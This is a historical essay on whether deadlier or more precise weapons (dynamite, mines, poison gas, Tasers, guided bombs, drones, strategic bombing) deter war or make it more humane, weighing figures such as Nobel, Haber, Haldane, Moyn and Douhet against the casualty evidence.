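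Bertha von Suttner spent about a week in Paris in 1875 or 1876 as Nobel's prospective secretary. She recalled him saying that he wished he could produce a substance or machine "of such frightful efficacy for wholesale devastation" that war would become impossible. He had patented dynamite years before, so he evidently did not think it was that substance. Armies used dynamite for demolition, but it was a poor filling for shells because the shock of firing could set it off inside the gun.

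By the time of the Zurich conversation, Nobel did have a product for armies: ballistite, a nearly smokeless gunpowder. He had applied for a patent on it in 1887 and had sold it to the Italian government. Abrams cites a letter of November 1889 in which Nobel asked Suttner what he should do with his new powder if universal peace broke out. In 1894 he bought the Bofors gun factory in Sweden. Peter Nobel reports that Alfred hoped it would compete with English and German firms, even as he wished other arms makers in hell.

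The deterrence argument was convenient for Nobel once he was selling ballistite, but if Suttner's memory of Paris is accurate, he had held it for more than ten years before then. He was probably sincere, although he had grown up in the arms trade, since his father made naval mines for Russia.

In January 1893, four months after Zurich, Nobel also wrote to Suttner with a plan for preventing war that required no new weapon. All states would agree to turn together against whichever of them attacked first, which would force even the most quarrelsome state to go to a tribunal or keep quiet. The plan was an early form of collective security.

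### The missing obituary

In the same letter, Nobel told Suttner that he wanted to leave money for a peace prize. The usual explanation for this wish is a mistaken obituary. After his brother Ludvig died in Cannes in 1888, a French newspaper supposedly confused the two men and announced that "the merchant of death" was dead.

Andrews notes that historians have never found an original copy of the obituary. Its supposed wording also varies. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Blame Sloppy Journalism for the Nobel Prizes*, Nobel "became rich by finding ways to kill more people faster than ever before", while in Andrews's version he grew rich from new ways to "mutilate and kill". Sachs traces the story's spread to two biographies, by Nicholas Halasz in 1959 and Kenne Fant in 1991. Sachs did find a notice in *Le Figaro* that confused the brothers and described the dead man as someone who could "not very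 easily pass for a benefactor of humanity". Nobel may well have read it and disliked it, but he had been on bad terms with the French press for years, and Sachs doubts that a newspaper item would have made him rewrite his will.

The dates fit Suttner's influence better than guilt. In Zurich, Nobel asked her to inform and convince him, and promised that he would then "do something great for the movement". She kept sending him material, and by March 1893 he had drawn up a will with a bequest for her Austrian Peace Society. In his final will, of November 1895, he dropped that bequest and created the peace prize. Guilt may have played some part, but Peter Nobel finds no evidence for it.

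### Weapons that would make attack useless

Nobel argued that the threat of punishment would stop war, because both sides would suffer unbearably if they fought. Other inventors expected their weapons to keep the peace by making attacks fail, which strategists now call deterrence by denial.

Robert Fulton, the American engineer better known for steamboats, made this kind of argument for the underwater mine, which he called a torpedo, in *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions* (1810). He blamed navies for much of the world's fighting because they let strong states prey on other countries' trade. If a cheap explosive charge could sink an expensive warship, he argued, navies would become worthless and the seas would be free to everyone. He had offered his inventions to Napoleon's France and then to Britain, and in October 1805 he blew up a brig off the English coast to show British officers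 what a mine could do. Admiral Lord St Vincent thought the prime minister was a fool to encourage a type of warfare that Britain, which already commanded the seas, did not need and could only lose by.

St Vincent had found a weakness in Fulton's scheme. The states best able to develop the mine also had the most to lose from it, so they had good reason to look for countermeasures.

Mines did work in places. During the Crimean War, Nobel's father Immanuel supplied them to Russia for use in the Gulf of Finland. The British admiral Charles Napier explained his limited success there partly by saying that the gulf "was full of infernal machines", a remark that Peter Nobel quotes. Immanuel later described his system in a book whose French title presented it as a way to defend harbours without expensive forts and with a saving of men. This humanitarian rationale proved partly right. The mines helped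 keep a fleet at a distance and probably prevented some deaths on both sides, but the war continued in the Crimea and elsewhere. At the Dardanelles in 1915, mines sank three Allied battleships in a day. The Allies responded by landing an army on the Gallipoli peninsula, beginning a campaign that killed more than 100,000 men.

Orville Wright made the same kind of argument about scouting aircraft. In an interview during the Second World War, he conceded that the brothers had been wrong to hope their invention would bring lasting peace, but he did not regret making it.

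Nikola Tesla made both kinds of argument. In his 1898 patent for a radio-controlled boat, he wrote that its "certain and unlimited destructiveness" would tend to "bring about and maintain permanent peace among nations". This was presumably the belief he disowned in 1935, when he proposed a particle beam that would make attacks fail instead. Even on his own assumptions, the first country to build the beam could attack its neighbours without fear of retaliation, so peace would begin only once every country had one.

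### Bloch's forecast

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier with no weapon to sell, published a six-volume study in 1898 of what existing weapons would do in a war between great powers. He gave particular weight to the magazine rifle and to smokeless powder, a version of which Nobel was selling. A soldier in a trench could now fire quickly and accurately at long range without smoke revealing his position, and attackers crossing open ground would need an enormous advantage in numbers. Bloch expected both sides to dig in, making the spade as important as the rifle. With armies of millions unable to win decisively, the war would drag on until food and credit ran out, and societies would collapse into famine and revolution. He concluded that a great war had become impossible, except as a form of suicide.

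Bloch's forecast described the First World War remarkably well. He foresaw the trenches, the stalemate and the economic exhaustion, and revolutions did bring down the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies. He underestimated how long governments could keep going by borrowing, rationing and conscription. His larger mistake was to suppose that a war with no sensible outcome would not start, as one did sixteen years after his book appeared.

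Some soldiers drew other conclusions from the same facts. In Manchuria in 1904 and 1905, Japanese infantry captured entrenched Russian positions with terrible losses, and many European officers took this as proof that determined troops could still attack. Alfred von Schlieffen, who led the German general staff until 1906, shared much of Bloch's economic pessimism and also thought that modern industrial states could not afford a long war. Bloch had used that forecast to argue for peace, but Schlieffen inferred that Germany had to win a short war by attacking fast and with everything it had.

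### Why the argument failed before 1945

The deterrence argument has some merit even for the period before 1914. After France and Prussia made peace in 1871, more than forty years passed without a war among the major powers of western and central Europe, while their weapons became far deadlier. Fear of those weapons may have helped to settle a crisis or two. But alliances, prosperity and skilful diplomacy are at least as plausible as causes of the peace, and the war that ended it killed roughly ten million soldiers.

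Deterrence works when a government expects the damage from fighting to outweigh what it would otherwise gain from war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values victory at +100, defeat at −100 and continued peace at 0, and thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. Before counting the damage from fighting, war is worth 60 − 40 = +20. If that damage is 10, war is worth +10 and the government attacks. If terrible new weapons raise the damage to 50, war is worth −30 and the government stays at peace, as Nobel expected.

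But leaders act on the losses they expect. If they think there is a 70% chance of a quick campaign with losses of only 5, and a 30% chance of a long one with losses of 50, the expected loss is 18.5. War is then worth +1.5, so they attack. In 1914 they had recent examples to encourage them. Prussia had beaten Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and in 1870 it captured the French emperor about six weeks after France declared war. Germany's plan in 1914 allowed about as long to defeat France.

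Some leaders expected a long war. Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, had warned the Kaiser of a long and wearisome struggle, and Britain's war minister, Lord Kitchener, began planning for three years of fighting in August 1914. Leaders may accept a war they expect to be dreadful if they think peace is getting worse. In the example, suppose the government fully expects the cost of 50 but believes that a rival is growing stronger every year, so that continued peace is worth −40 to it. War at −30 is then the better choice. Germany's generals reasoned similarly about Russia, whose rearmament programme they expected to be complete by about 1917. Austria-Hungary's leaders had similar fears about the survival of their empire. A more frightening weapon does not remove this motive, and can strengthen it if the rival is the one acquiring the weapon.

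The effects of new weapons were also hard to predict and rarely stayed the same for long. Nobody could show a government in advance what a war with magazine rifles and smokeless powder would be like, and a general who doubted Bloch could find a battle to support his doubts. Once fighting began, armies adapted, which reduced the harm each weapon did and allowed the war to go on. Nobel had imagined destruction in a second, but at Verdun in 1916 France and Germany each lost several army corps' worth of men over about ten months, and both kept sending replacements.

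None of these weapons guaranteed that a government would be ruined if it attacked. Mines threatened ships and machine guns threatened infantry, but the people who decided on war mostly stayed well behind the front. An attacker could hope to destroy the enemy's army before it did much damage in return. Abrams sees a glimpse of mutual nuclear deterrence in Nobel's Zurich remark. The remark does come close, but it was about two army corps, and a government that lost a corps could raise another and might still win the war.

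## Poison gas, stun guns and guided bombs: weapons presented as less cruel

Nobel and Bloch expected dreadful weapons to discourage war. Others have instead defended new weapons as less cruel than those already in use. This argument depends on the new weapon replacing a worse one, and on people not using it much more often than the old one.

Suppose an old weapon kills 20 of every 100 people it hits, and a new one kills 2. Using the new weapon on 100 people saves 18 lives if the old one would otherwise have hit all of them, but adds 2 deaths if it would have hit none. The new weapon saves lives overall if more than 10% of its victims would otherwise have been hit by the old one, a threshold found by dividing the new death rate by the old (2 ÷ 20). That condition is easy to meet, but the calculation assumes that the new weapon does not increase deaths from the old one.

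### Playfair and Mahan

In 1854, during the Crimean War, the chemist Lyon Playfair proposed that Britain fire shells of cacodyl cyanide, a poisonous arsenic compound, at the Russians. Officials objected that this was as bad as poisoning the enemy's wells. Playfair disagreed, because armies already filled shells with molten metal, which killed men horribly, and he expected his vapour to kill them without suffering. He had little reason to expect the gas to kill painlessly. Robert Bunsen, the German chemist who had studied these compounds, had lost the sight of one eye in an explosion and nearly died of arsenic poisoning. Playfair also thought that more destructive weapons would end wars sooner.

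At the 1899 Hague conference on limiting war, the American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, opposed a ban on gas shells. He argued that nobody could know whether the shells would be cruel because nobody had yet made a practical one, and that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too. He also saw no logic in forbidding navies to choke men with gas while allowing them to sink an ironclad at midnight and drown several hundred sailors.

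Mahan was right that the delegates were judging a weapon they had never seen. But his comparison with drowning shows only that gas might be no worse than a torpedo. It gives no reason to think that a navy with gas shells would fire fewer torpedoes.

The ban passed without American support. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* barred its signatories from using projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread such gases, but it did not mention gas released from a cylinder on the ground.

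### What Haber told Hahn

In the winter of 1914–15, the German chemist Fritz Haber proposed that the army release chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it into enemy trenches. In January 1915 he met the radiochemist Otto Hahn in Brussels and recruited him for a special gas unit. According to Forschung Frankfurt's *Denn schliesslich hatte ich doch selbst diese Tragödie mit ausgelöst* (2004), Hahn objected that poison would violate the Hague Convention, and Haber answered that chemical weapons would save lives by shortening the war.

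On 22 April 1915 the Germans opened about 5,700 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front near Ypres in Belgium. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it sank into the trenches, where it damaged the lining of men's lungs and filled them with fluid. Friedrich (2016), in *A brief biography of Fritz Haber (1868-1934)*, gives at least 5,000 casualties, 1,000 of them dead. The defenders fled and left a wide gap in the line, but the German command had doubted that the gas would work and had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap.

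That failure leaves Haber a partial defence, since his weapon did break the line. But he needed the breakthrough to end the war quickly. Within three weeks the British had some protection against chlorine, and in September they released gas of their own. The chemist Emil Fischer had foreseen that the other side would copy the weapon and, as Friedrich records, wished for Haber's failure "from the bottom of [his] patriotic heart". Haber came to recognise the problem himself, and in 1917 he opposed using mustard gas unless Germany could win within a year, before its enemies could produce their own. Germany used it that July, and the French had it by the following summer.

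Distillations' *For the Sake of Science* (2021) recounts that Haber told Hahn early in 1918 that the war was lost. Hahn had seen the gas used on the eastern front, where the Russians had few masks. He and his comrades tried to revive dying Russians with their own breathing apparatus, and he later wrote that he "felt profoundly ashamed".

German officials also defended gas as the gentler weapon. *Defence of Use of Gas*, a press report of June 1915, quotes a semi-official article in the Cologne Gazette arguing that the Hague agreement was meant to prevent needless killing "when milder methods" were available. The article called the gases "stupefying", a poor description of chlorine. The University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front* quotes a postwar speech in which Haber argued that gas was "not in the least more cruel than flying pieces of metal", since it killed comparatively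 few of its victims and mutilated none. He admitted that nobody yet had statistics on the illnesses that might follow.

### Haldane's case for mustard gas

The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane (1925) gave the fullest defence of poison gas in *Callinicus*. A former soldier, he had been wounded by shells, buried alive and, in peacetime, gassed until he passed out. He considered the pain of being buried or gassed negligible beside that of "a good septic shell-wound". He also warned readers that he was the kind of person who would become important if gas warfare returned.

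Haldane based his defence of gas weapons on mustard gas, an oily liquid whose vapour blisters the skin, eyes and lungs. It caused about 150,000 British casualties, of whom fewer than 4,000 died, or roughly one in 40. He wrote that shells killed one in three of their casualties. But he called the release of chlorine from cylinders "exceedingly cruel" and estimated that at least a quarter of the British soldiers it injured had died. He thought the politicians who wanted to ban gas were picturing the chlorine attacks of 1915.

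Haldane also explained how mustard gas might shorten a war. In 1918 neither side could use it to take ground, because the liquid stayed dangerous for days and kept the attackers out too. He imagined an army soaking an area about thirty miles long and ten deep, waiting two days for the blisters to develop, then sending in tanks with filtered air, followed by infantry resistant to the gas. He proposed Black soldiers for this infantry, because American army tests had classed 80% of Black recruits as very resistant and only 20% of white ones. An army with far more gas than its enemy might then advance two or three miles a day, with fewer deaths on both sides than in the battles of the First World War.

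The American figures support his main comparison. *Poison Gas One of Most Humane Weapons of War*, a newspaper report from Washington, summarises an analysis by the army's Surgeon General, Merritte Ireland:

| Cause | American battle casualties | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 74,770 | 1.87% |
| Shells, bullets and other weapons | 199,447 | 23.1% |

Ireland's office made an arithmetic error when it concluded that a gassed man had 12 times as many chances of recovery. His risk of dying was about 12 times lower, but his chance of surviving was only about 1.3 times as high, at 98% instead of 77%.

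The comparison between gas and other weapons is fairly robust. Much of the difference comes from men who died before reaching a hospital. The army counted about 34,000 immediate battlefield deaths and attributed only about 200 to gas, though burial parties often could not tell what had killed a man whose body a shell had torn apart. But even if gas had caused 2,000 of those deaths, its death rate would have been about 4.4%, still far below that of other weapons.

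Dividing 1.87 by 23.1 gives a break-even point of about 8%. If shells or bullets would otherwise have hit more than one in twelve of the gassed Americans, gas saved American lives on this simple count. If they would have hit all of them, gas saved nearly 16,000 lives. If they would have hit none, it caused about 1,400 extra deaths. Haldane's case is therefore better than most people would expect. It fails for chlorine used against men without masks, because chlorine then kills a quarter of its victims. That is no better than the death rate for the weapons in the second row, so chlorine would save no lives even if it replaced them completely.

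### Gas and shells together

Armies replaced some explosive shells with gas shells. Friedrich reports that by the end of the First World War, gas shells made up about half of German artillery ammunition, 35% of French, 25% of British and 20% of American. A gun firing mustard gas could not fire high explosive at the same time, so some soldiers probably got blisters instead of worse wounds.

But armies mostly used gas to make their other weapons more effective. Men who wore respirators for hours grew exhausted, saw badly and fired more slowly, so they were less able to resist an attack with shells and rifles. Haldane described how armies used mustard gas to thin out defending units in the days or weeks before an assault. A soldier killed by a shell that his mask had kept him from seeing was recorded as a shell death. Haber's "variegated shelling" similarly used one gas to make another more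 effective. German gunners first fired an irritant that got through the mask filters, then fired a lethal gas when men tore off their masks to sneeze or vomit.

Haldane told a story that helps explain why. In 1915 a British chemist offered mustard gas to a general, who asked whether it killed. When the chemist said it would only disable men temporarily, the general replied, "we want something that will kill". Haldane meant the story as a joke against generals, but it also raises a problem for his argument, because soldiers like this one would decide how to use the gas.

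Gas did not end the war either. Haldane believed that the prospect of large British supplies had "a good deal to do" with Germany's acceptance of the armistice. Friedrich credits the collapse of the German economy, which fits better with how little mustard gas the British had fired by then. He cites an estimate that gas killed 90,000 and injured 1.3 million in all armies. About 6.5% of gas casualties therefore died, more than three times the American rate, largely because many victims had poor masks or none.

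Haldane was also too confident about recovery. He said that one in 200 mustard-gas casualties was left permanently unfit, and he dismissed the rumour that the burns would cause cancer. Faith notes in *Gas Warfare* that the long-term effects were still disputed after the war. Later studies of workers who made the gas found high rates of lung cancer, and doctors now class it as a carcinogen.

### Gas against people without masks

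The low death rates of 1918 depended on respirators, training and hospitals. Armies that used gas in later wars usually chose enemies who had none of these. Italy sprayed mustard gas from aircraft on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China from 1937. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and in March 1988 it killed between 3,000 and 5,000 people in a day in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Syrian forces killed hundreds with the nerve agent sarin in Ghouta, near Damascus, in 2013.

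Friedrich writes that the work on fumigants at Haber's institute probably included Zyklon B. After Haber's death, the Nazis used Zyklon B to murder people in the extermination camps, including several members of his family.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but it let states keep their stocks, and many reserved the right to retaliate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans making and holding the weapons. After Ethiopia and Halabja, it is hard to believe that a ban could lead to more deaths by sending armies back to explosives, as Haldane's argument implies. The victims there could not have protected themselves as the soldiers of 1918 did.

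Tear gas comes closest to the humane weapon Haldane wanted. He called it "the most humane weapon ever invented" and described a German attack in the Argonne in 1915 that temporarily blinded some 2,400 French soldiers, whom the Germans then led away almost unhurt. He suggested that future wars could be humane if armies agreed to use only tear gas and wear no goggles, but he knew they would not. When American forces used tear gas in Vietnam, officials at first presented it as a way to spare civilians, but troops soon used it to drive people out of bunkers and tunnels into bombs and gunfire.

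Haldane also explained why chemists could not put an enemy to sleep with a vapour. The dose would have to fall within a narrow range between having no effect and killing. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-based anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen held more than 800 hostages. The gas probably prevented the gunmen from setting off their bombs, but it also killed most of the roughly 130 hostages who died. That may have been a success compared with a massacre, but better preparation by the ambulance crews would have saved many more hostages.

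### Stun guns

The Taser is a more promising case, because police face rules and reviews that armies mostly do not. It fires two barbed darts on wires and sends pulses of current between them, which lock the muscles for a few seconds. Jack Cover, an American physicist, developed it around 1970. Rick Smith, who co-founded the company now called Axon, has often said he went into the business after a gunman killed two young men he had known at school. He wants to make the bullet obsolete, and in 2022 Axon set a goal of halving gun deaths between American police and the public within ten years.

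Smith claims that officers will use Tasers instead of guns. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) tested this claim in Chicago, where police limited Tasers mainly to sergeants and training officers until 2010, then extended them to ordinary patrol officers. Ba and Grogger compared the department's records of force and injuries before and after the change. Taser use rose sharply but at first replaced little other force. After the department retrained its officers, Tasers replaced more of both milder and more severe kinds of force. Injuries to officers fell, but injuries to civilians did not, and Ba and Grogger found no evidence that police fired their guns less.

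Shootings are rare compared with other uses of force, so the study could have missed a modest fall in them. But nothing in it supports Smith's main promise. It also found that Tasers partly replaced milder force. An officer who shocks a man instead of grabbing his arm has used more force, even if the same officer might have used a baton on somebody else.

Other research is more favourable to the Taser. MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith (2009), in *The Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events*, examined 24,380 incidents in 12 American police departments. After allowing for differences between the incidents, they found that both suspects and officers were less likely to be hurt when police used a stun gun. Because this comparison included only incidents in which police used force, it would miss any increase in how often they did so. But the researchers also tracked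 monthly injury rates in two of the departments, and these fell by 25% to 62% after Tasers were introduced.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. People break bones and hit their heads in a struggle on the ground, and a Taser can end the struggle from a few metres away, so it is quite believable that Tasers reduce injuries when they replace fists and batons. They are less likely to replace guns, because American officers usually shoot when they believe that someone is about to kill, and most would not want to rely on two darts that might miss or catch in a thick coat. Some officers do try a Taser in these situations. *When Tasers Fail* (APM Reports, 2019) found more than 250 cases over three years in which police shot someone dead after a Taser had failed to subdue them.

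Stun guns also kill some people who would probably have survived other treatment. By 2017 Reuters had identified about 1,000 deaths in the United States after police used a Taser, and coroners had named the weapon as a cause or contributing factor in 153 of them. Lee and colleagues surveyed Californian cities for *Relation of Taser (Electrical Stun Gun) Deployment to Increase in In-Custody Sudden Deaths* (2009). They found that sudden deaths in custody rose about sixfold in the first full year after police received Tasers, then returned to their earlier level, though the numbers in each city were small. Departments may have used the weapon too freely at first and then tightened their rules, which would explain the pattern.

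A randomised trial suggests that carrying a Taser can make encounters more violent even if nobody fires it. Ariel and colleagues (2019), in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, assigned some shifts of the City of London Police to carry visible Tasers and others to go without. Officers used force 48% more often on the Taser shifts, and assaults on officers roughly doubled, although officers fired the Tasers only twice. One possible reason is that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. Most British police carry no gun, so there were very few police shootings for Tasers to replace.

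More recent figures are not encouraging for Smith. The Associated Press and its partners reported in 2024 that, over a decade, more than 1,000 people had died after American police subdued them by means that were not supposed to kill, including Tasers, restraint and blows. The Washington Post counted about 1,000 fatal police shootings in 2015 and more than 1,100 in 2023, long after most departments had bought Tasers. Nobody knows how many fatal shootings there would have been without Tasers.

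### Guided bombs

With bombs, the improvement in accuracy is beyond dispute. Engineers measure it by *circular error probable*, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the bombs land. If misses scatter evenly in all directions, the chance that a bomb lands within a distance *r* of the target is

**1 − 0.5^(r²/CEP²)**

Suppose a crew has to land a bomb within 10 metres of a bridge support. If half of its unguided bombs land within 100 metres of the support, each has a 0.7% chance of landing close enough, and the crew needs about 330 to be 90% sure of a hit. If half of its guided bombs land within 5 metres, each has a 94% chance. Nearly all of the 330 unguided bombs would land elsewhere, often on houses.

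In Vietnam the difference was almost as large. American aircraft flew more than 800 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in the 1960s without bringing it down. In May 1972, 14 aircraft succeeded in one raid, mostly with bombs that steered towards a laser spot on the target.

Civilian deaths in later air campaigns fell too, as far as rough counts can show:

| Campaign | Guided share of bombs | Civilian deaths | Attack sorties | Deaths per 100 sorties |
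|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi and Haiphong, December 1972 | Very few | About 1,600 | About 730 | About 220 |
| Serbia and Kosovo, 1999 | About a third | About 500 | About 10,500 | About 5 |
| Libya, 2011 | Nearly all | At least 72 | About 9,700 | At least 0.7 |

The first row uses North Vietnamese figures and counts only sorties by B-52s, each of which carried far more bombs than a modern fighter. The other two use counts by Human Rights Watch, which investigated only some of the strikes in Libya. Many of the later sorties dropped nothing. Better guidance probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The argument that guided bombs are less cruel worked best in Libya, where NATO governments had already decided to bomb, guided bombs replaced unguided ones, and commanders called off attacks when they saw civilians nearby.

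An accurate bomb can still kill civilians if it is aimed at the wrong place. In *Off Target* (2003), Human Rights Watch examined 50 American air strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders during that year's invasion. None killed its intended target, and together they killed dozens of civilians. The Americans had located many of the leaders by their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about 100 metres, a margin of error perhaps ten times that of the bombs.

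Commanders can also use accuracy to attack more targets, including targets in crowded places that they would once have avoided. Even an accurate 900-kilogram bomb can destroy the building next to its target. In 2017 the American-led coalition drove the Islamic State group out of the Syrian city of Raqqa, using guided bombs and a great deal of ordinary artillery. Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars counted more than 1,600 civilian deaths, and the fighting left most of the city in ruins. In Gaza, more than half of the bombs Israel had dropped were guided, according to an American intelligence assessment that CNN reported in December 2023. By the end of November 2025 the Gaza health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war, a figure that includes fighters.

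Official figures can understate how often these weapons kill civilians. For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) visited the sites of nearly 150 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied a rate of about one in 157.

### Drones

Armed drones seem to offer a further improvement, because an operator can watch a target for hours before firing, at no personal risk. The results have been uneven. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 430 American strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, which killed 2,515 to 4,026 people, including 424 to 969 civilians. Civilian deaths fell to almost none after 2012, when the United States was making fewer strikes and had tightened its rules. But in Afghanistan, Lewis and Holewinski (2013) reported in *Changing of the Guard*, drone strikes had been about ten times as likely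 as strikes by piloted aircraft to cause civilian casualties, and they recommended better training for the crews.

Whether drones saved lives in Pakistan depends on what would have happened without them. Pakistani ground offensives in the same region used artillery and drove more than a million people from their homes, and drone strikes look less destructive than another such offensive. But the United States was unlikely to send soldiers or bombers into Pakistan hundreds of times, so in many cases the alternative to a drone strike was probably no strike.

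Russia's use of small drones in Ukraine is strong recent evidence that accuracy protects civilians only if the operator wants to protect them. The drones carry cameras, so their pilots can follow individual people and cars and steer the drones onto them, which is impossible with an unguided shell. United Nations monitors counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones up to April 2025. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians with drones around Kherson.

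### Moyn's objection

In *Humane* (2021), the historian Samuel Moyn accepts that American war became less brutal after Vietnam and argues that this helped make it endless. He contends that once lawyers, officials and the public focused on how the United States fought, they paid less attention to whether it should be fighting at all. Torture and civilian deaths caused scandals that the wars did not. President Obama could present drone strikes as lawful and careful, and so continue a campaign that a bloodier method might have discredited. Moyn takes part of the idea from Leo Tolstoy, who feared that making war more humane would help people accept it, and he admires Bertha von Suttner, who wanted to abolish war rather than make it more humane.

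Moyn's critics have good replies. Brutality has often failed to stop wars. The First World War lasted more than four years, and the American war in Vietnam lasted longer still. The United States ended conscription in 1973, lost few soldiers to drone warfare and paid for its later wars by borrowing, and any of these could explain why voters tolerated those wars. Some critics also thought Moyn unfair to people who worked to restrain the wars, such as the late Michael Ratner, a lawyer who won Guantánamo prisoners the right to challenge their detention. Moyn had criticised Ratner for helping to make the war on terror more acceptable. Ratner's colleagues Joseph Margulies and Baher Azmy answered in Just Security in 2021 that he had also opposed the wars, and that the prisoners needed a lawyer whatever the effect on public opinion.

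Some experimental evidence supports Moyn's argument. In survey experiments, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) found that Americans were more willing to back an attack by drones than one by ground troops. But drones protect the attacker's soldiers as well as foreign civilians, and voters may care more about the soldiers. If so, the extra support comes mainly from the attacker's own safety, which Gatling's customers already had in colonial wars. Making war crueller to foreigners would then do little to end it.

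The effect Moyn describes would also have to be large to outweigh the gain. If guided weapons cut the yearly deaths in a war by 90%, the war would have to last ten times as long to kill as many people, and few wars are prolonged that much. The objection is much stronger for wars and strikes that a government would not have begun without a clean way to fight them, because otherwise they would have killed no one.

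## Bombing cities to shorten wars

Moyn worries that gentler weapons make wars longer. The airmen who planned to bomb cities argued that a more terrible war would end sooner. Instead of soldiers fighting through the trenches, bombers would fly over them and destroy the enemy's cities or the industries that supplied its army. Either civilians would lose the will to go on or the army would run out of weapons, and the government would have to make peace.

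In terms of the bookkeeping formula, the airmen proposed to expose millions more people to death and offset this by shortening wars. This could reduce total deaths. The First World War killed nearly 200,000 soldiers a month on average, so a bombing campaign that killed half a million civilians but ended such a war a year early would have saved well over a million lives. The argument therefore depends on whether bombing ends wars early.

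### Douhet's calculation

Giulio Douhet, an Italian army officer, made the best-known case for bombing cities to shorten wars in *The Command of the Air* (1921). According to Classics of Strategy, he wanted to spare future armies a stalemate like that of the First World War.

He first calculated that if 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or gas could destroy everything within 25 metres, 10 tonnes could destroy a circle 500 metres across. The casings would weigh another 10 tonnes, so ten aircraft carrying two tonnes each could carry the bombs. An air force of 1,000 bombers, with half of them flying each day, could wreck 50 such areas a day. The explosives would break the buildings open, the incendiaries would set them alight, and the gas would keep the firefighters away.

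Douhet predicted that as news of the bombing spread, inhabitants of cities not yet bombed would flee to the countryside, and the people would "rise up and demand an end to the war" before their army and navy had mobilised. His evidence was thin. He cited a panic in Brescia, where mourners at a funeral for bombing victims mistook a bird for an enemy aircraft.

He called this kind of war tragic but wrote, "Mercifully, the decision will be quick", and thought that such wars might prove "more humane than wars in the past" because they would shed less blood in the long run. He saw no effective defence against bombers, so he advised each country to endure the enemy's attacks and hit back harder. He also noted that whichever side struck first would have the advantage. This seriously weakens the humanitarian argument, because governments that believe in a first-strike advantage have a reason to start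 a war they might otherwise have avoided.

### Trenchard and the munitions workers

Britain had reached similar ideas after German aircraft bombed London in 1917. General Jan Smuts then advised the cabinet that devastating enemy cities and industry from the air might become the principal form of war. The government created the Royal Air Force (RAF) the next year, and Hugh Trenchard led it through the 1920s. He claimed that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one. Venable's book review, *The Royal Flying Corps, the Western Front*, describes this ratio as "seemingly wrought out of thin air".

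Trenchard set out his case in a memorandum of May 1928, reprinted in an appendix to *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942*, a dissertation from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. He argued that an army has to beat the enemy's army before it can reach the factories behind it, but an air force can attack them directly. He also argued that factory workers, who lack soldiers' weapons and discipline, would not stay at their lathes under repeated attack. He gave the example of a town that was raided only seven times in the First World War but sounded 107 alarms, each of which stopped work for the day.

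He insisted that the targets must be military, and rejected bombing a city "for the sole purpose of terrorising the civilian population". He wrote that terrorising munitions workers so that they stayed away from work was "an entirely different matter". Munitions workers lived near their factories, among many other people, so a bomber crew could rarely have kept to this distinction. He did not claim that bombing could win a major war without armies and navies.

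Trenchard used the word "humane" more narrowly, for bombing rebellious tribes in Iraq. In a speech at Cambridge in April 1925, which *The Royal Air Force at 7* reproduces from the magazine *Flight*, he said that this had caused fewer deaths on both sides than sending soldiers, and that the aircraft was therefore "a humane weapon". Scoop's *How The United States Reversed Its Policy On Bombing Civilians* quotes a report on the same bombing by Arthur Harris, who flew in Iraq and later led the RAF's bombers against Germany. Harris wrote that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a full-sized village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its people.

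At Cambridge, Trenchard also said that if he had the casting vote he would "abolish the air", because it would do more harm in war than good in peace. He thought war between two air powers would be nothing like policing Iraq. By 1928 he was relying largely on an argument similar to the build-it-first one, that Britain's enemies would bomb its cities whatever Britain decided, so it had to be ready to do the same.

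### Mitchell and the Air Corps Tactical School

Billy Mitchell, who had commanded American combat squadrons in France, made the short-war argument to the American public. In *Winged Defense* (1925) he called air power "a distinct move for the betterment of civilization" because it would decide wars quickly. The army court-martialled him that year for accusing his superiors of negligence, and he resigned.

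Mason Patrick, the chief of the army's air service, was more tactful. He liked to quote the French marshal Ferdinand Foch, who thought that the "crushing moral effect" of large air attacks might make public opinion disarm a government. *The Development of Air Doctrine*, Greer's history of American air strategy, notes that Patrick used such quotations as propaganda in his campaign for a more independent air arm. Trenchard's memorandum contains the same passage from Foch. Airmen in both countries needed a way of winning wars that the army and navy could not take over. This is a reason to be suspicious of their forecasts, though most of them seem to have believed what they wrote.

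In the 1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama developed a different method. They believed that thousands of factories in a modern economy depended on a few sources of power, fuel, transport and parts, and that destroying those sources would stop the factories. *Vital and Vulnerable*, a chapter on the lectures of one instructor, Muir Fairchild, summarises his view that bombing civilians directly was unethical and less effective. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a volume on war and civilians, notes that many Americans shared the moral objection.

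This did differ from Douhet's approach, but the school still expected to win partly by making civilians give up. From Balloons to Drones' *The Strategic Triangle* describes 1936 lectures in which Harold George and Haywood Hansell proposed destroying carefully chosen points in a society to cause its "moral collapse". People would lose their electricity and jobs instead of their houses. West recounts in *Warden and ACTS* that several instructors moved to Washington and wrote the theory into the American air plan of August 1941.

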